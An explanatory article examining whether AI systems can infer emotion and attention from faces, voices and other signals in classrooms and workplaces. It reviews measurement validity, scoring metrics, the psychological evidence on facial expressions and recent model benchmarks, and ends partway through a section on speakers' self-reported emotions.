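# Can AI read attention and emotion in students and workers?

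## What the systems infer and how such a claim is tested

Emotion recognition software estimates what people feel from signals such as facial movement, tone of voice or heart rate. Related products estimate attention, or engagement, meaning involvement in a task. Researchers call all of this affective computing. Developers offer the software to schools, so that a teacher can see who is following the lesson, and to employers, who want to know how applicants and staff come across or how they are coping. Some companies were already trying out programs that tracked job applicants' faces during interviews when the Association for Psychological Science published *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019).

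A camera records only the light from a face, so the software has to infer confusion or boredom. It does this in several steps, some of which are much easier to check than others.

### From a frown to a decision

When a laptop's webcam films a pupil frowning at a fractions problem, the software finds her face and marks points, called landmarks, along her brows, eyelids, nose and lips. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that does this and then estimates muscle movements, gaze direction and one of eight emotion labels. Finding the face and placing the landmarks are geometric inferences that people can check by eye. Hu and colleagues compared the landmarks with points that people had placed by hand. On one set of photos, the average error was about 3% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. The gaze error was 2.6 degrees on one dataset and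 10.6 degrees on a harder one.

The software next estimates action units, which are coded movements of particular facial muscles. The pupil's frown combines action unit 4, which lowers the brows, with action unit 7, which tightens the eyelids. These codes come from the Facial Action Coding System, a manual for describing faces. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 consumer-product studies, notes that the manual contains no emotion words. Analysts need a separate set of rules to infer emotions from the codes, and the reviewed studies used such rules inconsistently.

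A classifier, a program that has learned from labeled examples to sort new ones, then goes from a description of the pupil's face, such as "brows lowered", to a claim about her mind, such as "confused". *ConfusionBench* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which action units 4 and 7 together were the most reliable facial signs of confusion. But people also scowl when they are angry or concentrating. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls this step from movement to state reverse inference. The teacher needs to know the probability that a frowning pupil is confused. A study showing that confused pupils often frown measures the probability that a confused pupil frowns, which can be very different if many pupils who are not confused also frown. Psychologists have long disputed how far faces support such inferences.

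Some systems assign a label directly from the image, without identifying action units first. *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (Ainebyona, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such prototype for lecture rooms. A camera at the front takes a picture every two seconds. The software matches each face to the student register, shrinks the face image to 64 by 64 pixels and passes it to a neural network. The network assigns probabilities to engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration, but has no label for a student who is calm or whose face shows no clear emotion. The software records the most probable label as the student's state for that moment.

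The instructor sees the results on a dashboard, which has a bar chart of the class's emotions, a line graph of those emotions over the lecture, and a page for each student's history. A figure such as "62% engaged" could be the model's estimated probability that a student is engaged in one picture, the share of pictures from the lecture labelled "engaged", or the share of students given that label at one moment, none of which measures how much of their attention a student gave the lecture.

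Finally, a teacher, tutoring program or manager responds to the inferred state, for example by slowing down, offering a hint or arranging a talk. This requires a further inference, that the state calls for that response. Dong and colleagues note that researchers often regard confusion as an inevitable part of effortful learning, so a student whom the software correctly labels as confused may still be better off without a hint.

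Besides cameras, these systems use microphones to record the pitch and pace of speech, and language models to classify the wording of chat messages. Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. Headsets measure the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, wristbands measure pulse and sweat, and software logs clicks and keystrokes. In each case, a program uses the signal to label the person's state, such as attentive or frustrated, and the label can be wrong even when the recording is accurate.

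### States that the labels run together

"Confused" might refer to a pupil's facial movements, what an onlooker thinks she feels (perceived emotion), or what she actually feels (felt emotion), which researchers usually measure by asking her. Careful developers distinguish between these. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that reports observable movements separately from passing states and lasting traits. They define its pain function as predicting the pain that observers perceive. They also distinguish the personality viewers perceive from the person's actual personality, and they restrict the function for actual personality to research because it does not perform well enough for real use.

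The gap between the emotion a person means to express and the one onlookers perceive can be measured. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked people to supply their own social media posts and name the emotion each post expressed. Three readers then judged each of 1,440 posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the readers' agreement was 0.57 with one another and 0.47 with the author, so some of what they agreed on was not what the author had meant. The study used posts with text and pictures rather than faces in a classroom, but the same thing can happen wherever onlookers supply the labels.

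Some studies also equate looking with paying attention. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) includes one prompt that has a model rate a student 0 for looking away from the screen or yawning, 2 for watching the screen and 3 for leaning forward. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) uses questions such as whether the student's gaze stays in one direction. These rules would count a student as attentive if she stared at the screen while planning her weekend, and as distracted if she looked at the ceiling to do a sum in her head. Mind wandering, a shift of attention from the task to unrelated thoughts, often has no visible sign.

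Attention is narrower than engagement. Khan, Abedi and Colella (2022), in *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement*, distinguish three parts of engagement: behavioral (turning up, staying on task), affective (excitement, for instance) and cognitive (investment in learning and willingness to take on a challenge). The behavioral part is the easiest to see on camera. Learning is different from engagement. It is a change in what a pupil knows or can do, and it takes a test or a piece of work to show it. A pupil can follow every word of a lesson on something she already knows and learn nothing. Similarly, a worker can seem friendly or busy without doing the job well.

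### Reliability and construct validity

In psychology, a construct is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or confusion. Psychologists have developed ways to test whether a score measures one. The first test is reliability, which means that the score stays about the same when the thing it measures stays the same. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill hardly changes that fast, so the score was probably at fault. Confusion is harder to test this way because it comes and goes within minutes, but an evaluator can at least film the same moment with two cameras, or change the lighting, and check whether the label stays the same.

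A program that detects frowns and prints "confused" could pass all of that, but it would lack construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI in psychology, credits Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work with the rule that a measure needs to be validated against the construct itself and not just a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Its example is a model that predicts depression from sleep patterns but may be detecting fatigue instead. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree and that the case for it draws on several kinds of evidence.

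To test the pupil's "confused" score, an evaluator would check whether it agrees with an independent measure of the same state. Such agreement is called convergent validity. The evaluator could interrupt pupils at random moments and ask whether they are confused, or have them explain the problem aloud. The second measure must also be sound. If it comes from another program that learned from onlookers' guesses, agreement proves little, and Jacobs and Wallach warn of a false sense of security in such cases.

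The score should also stay low for states other than confusion (discriminant validity). Testing this means scoring pupils who are concentrating, tired or squinting into the sun, because a score that rises for them too is measuring frowns rather than confusion.

Predictive validity is the extent to which a confusion score predicts outcomes outside the score that confusion ought to affect, such as mistakes on the next problem or requests for help. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from what machine learning researchers usually mean by prediction, which is guessing the labels on held-out examples.

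The evidence has to hold across people and settings. A score that is valid for adults in a quiet laboratory may not be valid for twelve-year-olds in a noisy room, for pupils who wear glasses, or in a country where people show confusion differently. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that users must examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context, and that higher stakes should require stronger evidence.

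### Why accuracy against labels is not enough

Most published results show how often a model's output matches a label, the answer recorded for each example. Wallach and colleagues call this "a single, very narrow definition of validity". The test is fair if the labels are right. Labels for facial landmarks mostly are, since people can see where an eyelid is, but labels for emotion or attention are usually somebody's guess.

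ConfusionBench, which was made more carefully than most such datasets, shows how these labels are produced. Dong and colleagues wanted to improve on DAiSEE, a widely used set of student videos with noisy crowdsourced labels. They cut the videos into two-second clips and had two AI models, Qwen and Gemini, pick out the ones that seemed to show confusion. Two researchers narrowed these down to 301, looking mainly for lowered brows and tightened eyelids. Two experts then judged whether each clip showed signs of confusion. They said yes for 224 clips and no for 31, and were unsure about 46. Dong and colleagues added more "not confused" examples by choosing clips that showed none of the signs on their list. The experts' judgments are surely better than crowdsourced labels, but nobody asked the students whether they were confused. A model that only detected frowns would therefore score well on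 this benchmark, whatever the students had felt.

Lecture-room labels can be even rougher. The DAiSEE annotators rated each clip for boredom, engagement, confusion and frustration, and Ainebyona and colleagues kept only the highest-rated one. They labelled one clip "Boredom" even though it was rated 2 for both boredom and engagement.

The labels are hard to check for the same reason. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) describes an attempt to relabel a large collection of face photos. The researchers found the new labels hard to validate because no ground truth existed. They asked people how strongly they perceived each emotion in a face, which is evidence only about perceived emotion. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) checks a well-known set of emotion-labeled Reddit comments for each kind of validity. The dataset's makers had reported how well raters agreed,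 but had not tested whether the labels were distinct from a comment's topic, style or length, or whether they predicted anything in the real world.

### Reading the scores

The usual scores can be misleading even when the labels are good. Accuracy, for example, is the share of answers that match the labels. If 10 clips in 100 show confusion, a program that never labels a clip "confused" is 90% accurate.

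Precision is the share of a program's flags that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 clips show confusion, and the program flags 12 clips, including 6 of those 10. Precision is 6/12, or 0.50, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), about 0.55.

Recall alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program can raise it by flagging almost everyone. In *MathBuddy* (2025), a test of a mathematics tutor, learners reviewed and corrected the emotion labels that the tutor had given their messages. The tutor had caught 98% of the negative emotions, but its overall accuracy was only 60% because it missed many of the neutral and positive ones.

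Precision depends heavily on the base rate, or how common the state is in the group. On the 450 clips of ConfusionBench, Gemini caught 199 of the 224 confused ones, a recall of 0.89, and wrongly flagged 66 of the other 226, which gave it a precision of 0.75. If only 5% of the clips from an ordinary lesson showed confusion and the model made errors at the same rates, then out of 1,000 clips it would flag about 44 of the 50 confused ones and 277 of the 950 others. Precision would drop to 0.14, so about six flags in seven would be false. Even 0.14 may be too high, because Gemini had helped to choose the confused clips. When Dong and colleagues ran it on ten five-minute videos, it flagged 201 episodes of confusion where the annotators had marked 101, and its precision was 0.38 under the more lenient way of matching them.

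Many models give each person a score, and the user decides how high a score must be to count as a flag. AUC measures how well such a model ranks people, without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random false one, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two confused pupils score 0.9 and 0.4 and two others score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a confused pupil with one of the others, and the confused pupil scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

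For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, and unlike ordinary correlation it penalizes a model that is consistently too high or too low:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + squared difference of the means)

If observers rate three clips 1, 2 and 3 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is only 0.25, because it also takes into account the difference of 2 between the means (the covariance and both variances are 2/3). Wu and colleagues report CCCs between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the dataset, for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and activation (calm to excited).

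It also matters whose faces are in the test. A person-independent test uses only people whose data the developers did not use in training. Otherwise, a model can do well by recognizing a face, a room or a sweater that appeared with the same label in the training data. Ainebyona and colleagues report 89.5% accuracy for their lecture-room system, but they took ten frames from each short clip and describe dividing the frames, not the students, into training and test sets. If they divided the frames at random, almost every test frame had near-copies in the training set. The 89.5% is therefore very weak evidence of how the system would do with a new class.

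Results vary with the dataset as well as with whether the people are new to the system. Wu and colleagues' detector of action units has an F1 of 0.77 on one set of faces and 0.30 on another, although its training data included examples from both. OpenFace 3.0 scored about 0.60 on a standard set called BP4D when Hu and colleagues tested it, and 0.28 when Wu and colleagues ran it on their own selection from the same set. These scores are for muscle movements, which a trained coder can check on the video.

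## Laboratory and field studies of how emotion shows in the face

The idea that a program could read feelings from the face comes from a much older psychological theory. Charles Darwin proposed in 1872 that particular facial movements go with particular emotions. In the 1960s and 1970s the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed this into what researchers now call basic emotion theory. It holds that a few emotions each evolved with a characteristic expression, which people everywhere make when they feel the emotion and recognize in others. The usual list has six: anger (a scowl), disgust (a wrinkled nose), fear (wide eyes and a gasp), happiness (a smile), sadness (a frown) and surprise (raised brows and a dropped jaw).

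The theory allows for angry people who do not scowl. Ekman and his colleagues introduced the term "display rules" for the norms about which feelings people may show, so an angry shop assistant who smiles at a rude customer does not contradict the theory. But for an onlooker to infer anger from a scowl, people must scowl often enough when they are angry and seldom enough when they are in other states.

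### Matching photographs to words

Ekman and Friesen's best-known evidence comes from the Fore of Papua New Guinea. In a study published in 1971, 189 adults and 130 children listened to short stories about emotional events and picked the matching face from a few photographs. They mostly picked the face that the theory predicted. Ekman also asked some Fore to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a story. He filmed nine of them, and 34 American students chose a word for each pose from a list of six, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Barrett and colleagues report that the students chose the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear.

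Many experiments have since used this method. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Elfenbein and Ambady statistically pooled the results of 87 experiments with more than 22,000 people. Depending on the emotion, viewers gave the predicted word about 72% to 93% of the time for faces from their own culture and 58% to 88% for faces from other cultures.

Almost all of this evidence is about perceived emotion. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused three questions: how faces move when people feel something, how accurately onlookers judge that feeling, and what onlookers see in a face regardless of the feeling. Researchers can use posed photographs to study only the third, because the people in them felt no emotion for onlookers to judge. Dawel and colleagues also report that two-thirds of the studies of face perception from 2000 to 2020 used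 pictures from just four sources, and that most of these pictures were posed. In their own new data, many such pictures did not look genuinely emotional to viewers.

The method can also inflate agreement. Suppose a story about anger comes with two photographs, a scowl and a smile. A participant who can tell only pleasant from unpleasant will choose the scowl every time. If the experimenter adds a frown, the same participant can rule out the smile and guess right half the time. Happiness was the only pleasant emotion in most of these experiments, so smiles were especially easy to identify. Participants also see the same words repeatedly and tend to give a new face a word they have not yet used. Barrett and colleagues cite an experiment in which a task of this kind produced apparent agreement about the expressions of invented emotions.

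A short list also keeps participants from giving other answers, such as saying that a scowling man looks puzzled. When researchers paired scowling faces with stories about determination or puzzlement, participants called the faces "determined" or "puzzled". One researcher restricted the choice of words and got people to agree that frowning faces showed fear.

People agree less about the emotion in a face when they name it in their own words. Srinivasan and Martinez (2018) had speakers of several languages do this for a range of faces. For the faces closest to the six classic expressions, the share of answers that matched the expected word or a synonym ranged from about 25% for the wrinkled nose to 49% for the smile. This method may understate agreement, because someone has to decide which answers count as synonyms and translations are inexact. Ekman also objected that words capture much of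 a face's information poorly. Agreement about posed faces is therefore probably lower than the classic studies suggest but higher than these answers suggest.

### The 2019 review

The editors of *Psychological Science in the Public Interest* asked a panel of researchers who disagreed with one another to review the evidence. The panel read about 1,000 papers over two and a half years, according to Scientific American's *Expression of Doubt* (2020).

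Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial expression has to meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it:

- Reliability: people make the face often when they feel the emotion. (For a test score, the same word means repeatability.)
- Specificity: people seldom make the face when they do not feel the emotion.
- Generalizability: both of these hold across studies, populations and cultures.
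- Validity: independent evidence shows that the person really is in that state.

They counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They took these cut-offs from earlier work, including papers by Ekman and by Dacher Keltner, another leading defender of basic emotion theory, so the theory's critics did not invent the standard.

For adults in industrialized countries, reliability was weak. Barrett said in a statement from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl at other times, such as when concentrating. The figure is about 30% in other accounts of this research, or about 35% in an essay republished by Pocket, which includes partial scowls.

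Barrett and colleagues could not calculate how often a scowl means something other than anger, because most studies had not reported how often people made the predicted face without feeling the predicted emotion. Without that figure, a school or an employer cannot tell how far to trust a scowl as a sign of anger.

The evidence on smiles was better. A Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips, is often taken as the sign of genuine happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* reexamines the studies that other psychologists had cited to defend the link with happiness, and concludes that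 none shows the smile to be purely a sign of felt pleasure.

Validity was the hardest criterion to test. Barrett and colleagues found no pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity that consistently identifies one emotion. Researchers therefore rely on what people report feeling, or assume that a given event, such as an electric shock, makes everyone feel the same thing. Both methods can be wrong, so the link between face and feeling may look weak partly because the feeling was poorly measured.

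### Remote societies and children

Until 2008, the claim that people everywhere recognize the six expressions rested largely on three articles, which covered four samples from small-scale societies. Newer studies, some in Africa and South America, have given it much less support. In work that Barrett and colleagues describe, Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania heard a story and chose between faces. They picked the predicted face more often than chance only if it differed from the alternative in pleasantness. Of the 27 participants with the least contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably matched the wide-eyed gasp to a story about fear. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the same gasp as a threat to attack.

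Hadza and Himba participants often named an action, such as "looking", instead of a feeling. The anthropologist Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman, wrote that researchers in the early studies responded to such answers by asking for an emotion word, which would have hidden this difference between cultures.

All of these studies tested how people interpret faces. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured how people in remote societies move their own faces during an emotion. The evidence therefore counts much more against the idea that people everywhere recognize emotions in faces the same way than against the idea that they express them the same way.

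Infants are useful to study because they cannot yet adjust their expressions to suit the people around them. In one study, experimenters held down one-year-olds' arms, expecting to make them angry. The predicted angry face appeared in 24% of the infants, the face for surprise in 54% and the face for joy in 25% (some made more than one). If the restraint startled or amused some infants, these figures understate the link between anger and its expression. But in another study, observers could judge from 11-month-olds' bodies whether they were angry or afraid, even though the infants' facial movements were the same in both situations.

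Older children are more like the pupils schools might monitor. Researchers filmed families at home for four days and identified situations likely to anger a child, such as homework and quarrels with siblings. In those situations, the children raised their voices 42% of the time and scowled 16% of the time. Preschoolers can already hide disappointment. When an unfamiliar adult gave them a nicely wrapped but disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses, they smiled and said thank you. A system that looked only at their mouths would have classed them as happy, but their lowered eyes and slumped shoulders showed disappointment.

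### Faces during an emotion

The most direct test is to induce an emotion, ask people what they feel and code their facial movements. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled such studies for the six classic emotions. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion only 13% of the time on average. Including partial expressions raised this to 23%. They also measured whether people who reported stronger feelings made stronger expressions. The average correlation was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

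Individual experiments illustrate these averages. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes one in which people watched the scene from *The Shining* where a man with an axe comes after his wife. The expression predicted for the reported emotion appeared in one of the 14 viewers who reported only disgust, none of the 11 who reported surprise, and both of those who reported only fear. In another experiment, people smiled during both a frustrating task and a delightful one. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (2017) reports that viewers' feelings about film clips predicted only three of 20 action units, though a study of about 30 people could easily have missed weaker links.

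Japanese volunteers in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019) could copy photographs of all the classic expressions, but when they acted out emotional scenarios, they clearly produced the predicted face only for happiness and surprise. Anatomy does not explain this gap, since the volunteers could make all the faces.

Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied photographs of actors, whose job is to make emotion visible. The photographer Howard Schatz had given the actors detailed scenarios that did not name an emotion, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. The researchers used 604 of the photographs. A group of 839 volunteers rated how strongly each scenario, without its photograph, evoked each of 13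 emotions. Three experts coded the actors' facial movements by hand because software had consistently miscoded some of them.

The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios. Only about half of all their scowls occurred in those scenarios, so an observer who read every scowl as anger would have been wrong about half the time. Reliability and specificity were moderate for fear, happiness and surprise, which was better than for anger. When Le Mau and colleagues kept only the most intense scenarios, the average share of false matches rose from 58% to 77%, possibly because those scenarios tended to evoke several emotions at once.

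Other volunteers rated the photographs, either alone or together with the scenario. Their ratings of the face and scenario together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). The face still had some influence, and anger was the only emotion for which the scenario did not outweigh it.

The study used still photographs of actors performing, and good actors may avoid obvious expressions, so it could overstate how much ordinary faces vary. It could also understate how often a scowl is misleading, because nearly all of Schatz's scenarios were emotional, whereas many people in a classroom are only concentrating. Barrett says in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* that companies claiming to detect anger probably have, at best, programs that detect scowling.

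### The case for characteristic expressions

Defenders of basic emotion theory say that the 2019 review criticized a version of it that nobody holds. Jessica Tracy, Disa Sauter and two other psychologists made this argument in a published reply, and Sauter told Scientific American that no emotion researcher she knew believed in a rigid one-to-one match between six emotions and six facial expressions. Tracy and Sauter want finer categories. "Happiness" covers joy, pride, compassion and more, and if these have different expressions, researchers who look for the same smile in all of them will find only a weak link between happiness and smiling, even if each emotion is strongly linked to its own expression.

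The theory has also changed. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. In their version, people signal emotion through the voice, gaze, posture and touch as well as the face, and the signal unfolds over time. Many of the negative findings about still faces therefore don't count against this version, but it is also a weaker basis for software that classifies one video frame at a time.

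In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion to Durán and Fernández-Dols from the same meta-analysis. They point out that the association between emotions and the predicted facial signals is up to 50% stronger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in social and personality research. They also argue that it would have been even larger if the main analyses had included studies that compare the same person at different moments, and had counted amusement as a form of happiness.

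These are good reasons to think that faces and feelings are related. But the comparison is with other findings in psychology, and most of those are not used to judge individuals. Dawel and colleagues, who cite both sides, conclude that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance would predict, but that the relationship is weak and variable.

Larger datasets have shown more regularity than the classic experiments. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (abstract reprinted in Bownds, 2020), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries for links between 16 types of facial expression and thousands of contexts, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each expression had its own set of associated contexts, and these associations were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. No laboratory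 study has covered nearly as wide a range of people and situations, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs.

However, the researchers did not know what anyone in the videos felt. A wedding guest may smile because guests are expected to. The finding that expressions vary with the occasion also fits Barrett's view that they depend on context.

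*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) comes closer to measuring felt emotion. Its researchers analyzed 45,231 recordings of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to videos, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that varied with the feelings people reported. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured perceived emotion in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. They had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate what the expressions conveyed. Using a neural network, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning in the resulting 423,193 expressions. Several of these researchers work at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition models. Both studies suggest that six categories are too few.

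The links between feeling and expression are strongest in studies that follow the same person over time. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis* (2024), the correlation between the intensity of players' feelings and of their expressions was 0.58 after points they won and 0.64 after points they lost. The odds that both independent coders noted a positive expression also nearly doubled with each one-step increase in positive feeling after a won point. Comparing players with themselves removes differences in how expressive people are, which may weaken the link in other studies. But this study distinguished only positive from negative expressions, and winning or losing a point is a much clearer event than following a lesson.

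### From an average to one person

Both sides can be right about the same numbers, because a link can be beyond doubt across thousands of observations and still be of little use for judging any one of them. If feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, the average correlation of 0.30 means that a person whose expression is stronger than average has about a 60% chance of also having a stronger feeling than average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With the tennis study's correlation of 0.60, the chance is about 70%.

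The odds can be worse when the emotion is rare. Suppose a camera records 2,000 separate moments in an office, and the worker is angry in 100 of them. Suppose also that people scowl in 25% of angry moments and in 5% of all others, because they are concentrating or the light is in their eyes:

| | Scowl | No scowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not angry | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
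| Total | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |

Scowling is five times as common when people are angry as when they are not, and any standard statistical test would detect the association. But only 25 of the 120 scowls come from an angry person, so a manager who treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about four times in five. The manager would also miss 75 of the 100 angry moments. Better cameras or more training on scowls would not help, because the program in this example already recognizes scowls perfectly.

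The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If people scowled in 1% of the moments when they were not angry, there would be 19 false alarms instead of 95, and 57% of scowls would occur when people were angry. This is why it matters that most production studies did not report how often the expression occurs without the emotion.

Averages over a group are more informative, because individual errors can partly cancel out. At the rates in the table, an audience that is angry 5% of the time scowls in 6% of moments, and one that is angry 25% of the time scowls in 10%. With enough observations, a researcher could tell which audience was angrier without knowing which members were angry. Aleix Martinez, one of the five reviewers, told Scientific American that software might be able to detect something about a group's average response, for instance to an advertisement. The comparison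 works only if the two audiences are alike in everything else that makes people scowl. A class working on a hard problem will scowl more than one watching a film, even if its pupils are content.

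## Tests of emotion-reading models against observers, self-reports and different groups of people

Emotion-reading software can learn to predict only the labels in its training data. In some datasets, the labels are the emotions actors were told to show, and in others they are the emotions observers perceived. Few datasets include what the people themselves said they felt.

### How datasets get their labels

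The older way to build a face dataset is to bring people into a studio and tell them which expressions to show. In *Not in My Face*, Mattioli and Cabitza (2024) reviewed 16 face datasets, several of them made this way. For the Radboud Faces Database, experts in facial coding coached 49 people through eight expressions, and 276 students then judged the pictures, with 82% overall agreement. Young children are harder to read. When 100 adults judged 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight copying expressions, they were right 66% of the time.

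Studio sets are small, so developers collected images from the web. FER-2013 contains 35,887 faces from Google image searches that combined 184 emotion words with terms for age, gender and ethnicity, after people removed the mislabeled ones. AffectNet, one of the most widely used sets, contains about 450,000 images found with 1,250 search terms. Annotators gave each image a category and also rated its valence and activation. Only 36,000 images had two annotators, who chose the same category 60.7% of the time.

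Percentages like these include agreement by chance, so researchers often report kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for studio portraits of 80 children and teenagers, but 0.31 for EMOTIC, a collection of photographs of people in everyday scenes for which raters chose from 26 emotions. On a similar measure, raters of video clips of children reacting to what they were watching scored between −0.16 and 0.64, where a negative value means less agreement than chance. Experts can code muscle movements more consistently than crowds can name emotions, but their work is slow. One person coded all 4,845 video frames in one set, so it is unknown how closely a second expert would have agreed.

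Many of the supposedly natural expressions in web photograph collections are also clearly posed. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, drew random samples of about 380 images each from AffectNet and RAF-DB, another large web collection. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet images and 35.3% of the RAF-DB images to be posed. Their signs of posing were a recognizable actor in a scene, a plain studio background, a person looking straight at the camera under artificial light, and a smile without raised cheeks. The last sign is doubtful, since raised cheeks are a poor guide to whether a smile is genuine, but the others are reasonable.

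Speech datasets vary in the same way. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used three. MSP-Podcast has 151,654 segments of podcast conversation that listeners rated. IEMOCAP has acted conversations, and MuSE has unscripted speech about the speakers themselves or other subjects. Only IEMOCAP and MuSE also include the speakers' own ratings of their valence and activation, and El-Tawil and her colleagues knew of no other speech datasets that do.

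### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Many developers now give pictures to a general-purpose model that accepts both images and text, instead of training a specialized one. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2025) tested 20 such models on 11,072 faces from the test portions of four datasets, including AffectNet and RAF-DB. Each model received a face and had to choose one emotion from a list of seven or eight, so random guessing would be right 12.5% to 14.3% of the time.

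Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 61.55%, and a free model, LLaVA-Next-34B, came within half a percentage point of it. Results depended heavily on the emotion. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82 for happiness, 60 for sadness, 49 for anger and 9 for contempt. Results also varied by dataset, with a best score of 79% on RAF-DB and 51% on AffectNet.

OpenAI's models did very badly, with GPT-4o scoring 22.86% and GPT-5 scoring 23.23%. On AffectNet, both were within a percentage point of guessing. Zhang and colleagues read the responses and found that most of the errors came from blurry images, which these models tended to label "neutral". Other models did far better on the same images, so blur cannot be the whole explanation. The GPT models were also more likely to answer "neutral" when they were unsure, and the list of emotions had no option for "cannot tell". The result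 is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-5 reads a sharp portrait. It matters more for classrooms, where a camera at the front captures each face in the back row as a few dozen blurred pixels. A model that labels blurry faces "neutral" would give those pupils that label whatever their expressions.

All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well match the labels more often, but that would be limited evidence that they read emotion better. A specialized model that Khan and Stinson tested scored 66% on AffectNet, while two human annotators agreed on 61% of the images they both labeled. These figures use different sets of categories, so they do not show that the model is more accurate than people. But they suggest that a model with a much higher score would be learning the habits of AffectNet's annotators rather than more about the people in the photographs.

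Some newer models also explain their answers, for example by pointing out a lowered brow. Zhang and colleagues trained one, UniFER-7B, which outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their benchmark. To create its training examples, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each face with the correct label and had it work backward from the label to the facial clues. They also gave it rules about which clues go with which emotion, such as frowning and wide-open eyes for anger. UniFER-7B therefore learned to give the textbook justification for a label. Such an explanation is not evidence that a pupil is angry, though a teacher might find it convincing.

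*OneEmo* (2026), which describes a model for recognizing and responding to emotions, has a similar weakness. Its developers graded the model's reasoning with a prompt that checks it against a list of visible facts. The prompt allows claims about a person's inner state as long as they don't contradict those facts. Very few claims about a feeling would contradict a list of visible movements, so the grader has little reason to mark down wrong ones.

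*Chehre* (2026), a set of short face videos built around emoji, takes a more careful approach. The model is told to classify only the visible expression and may answer "None". A second task tests whether the model can reproduce the spread of observers' answers. In some runs, the model does this by answering as different kinds of annotator. If half of the observers see worry and half see concentration, a model that reports the split gives a manager more accurate information than one that reports only one answer.

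### Speakers' own ratings

None of these benchmarks tests whether models can identify what people feel, but El-Tawil and colleagues tested this for speech and text in January 2026. They took models trained on listeners' ratings of podcasts and compared their output on the MuSE and IEMOCAP datasets with the emotions that other listeners perceived and those that the speakers reported.

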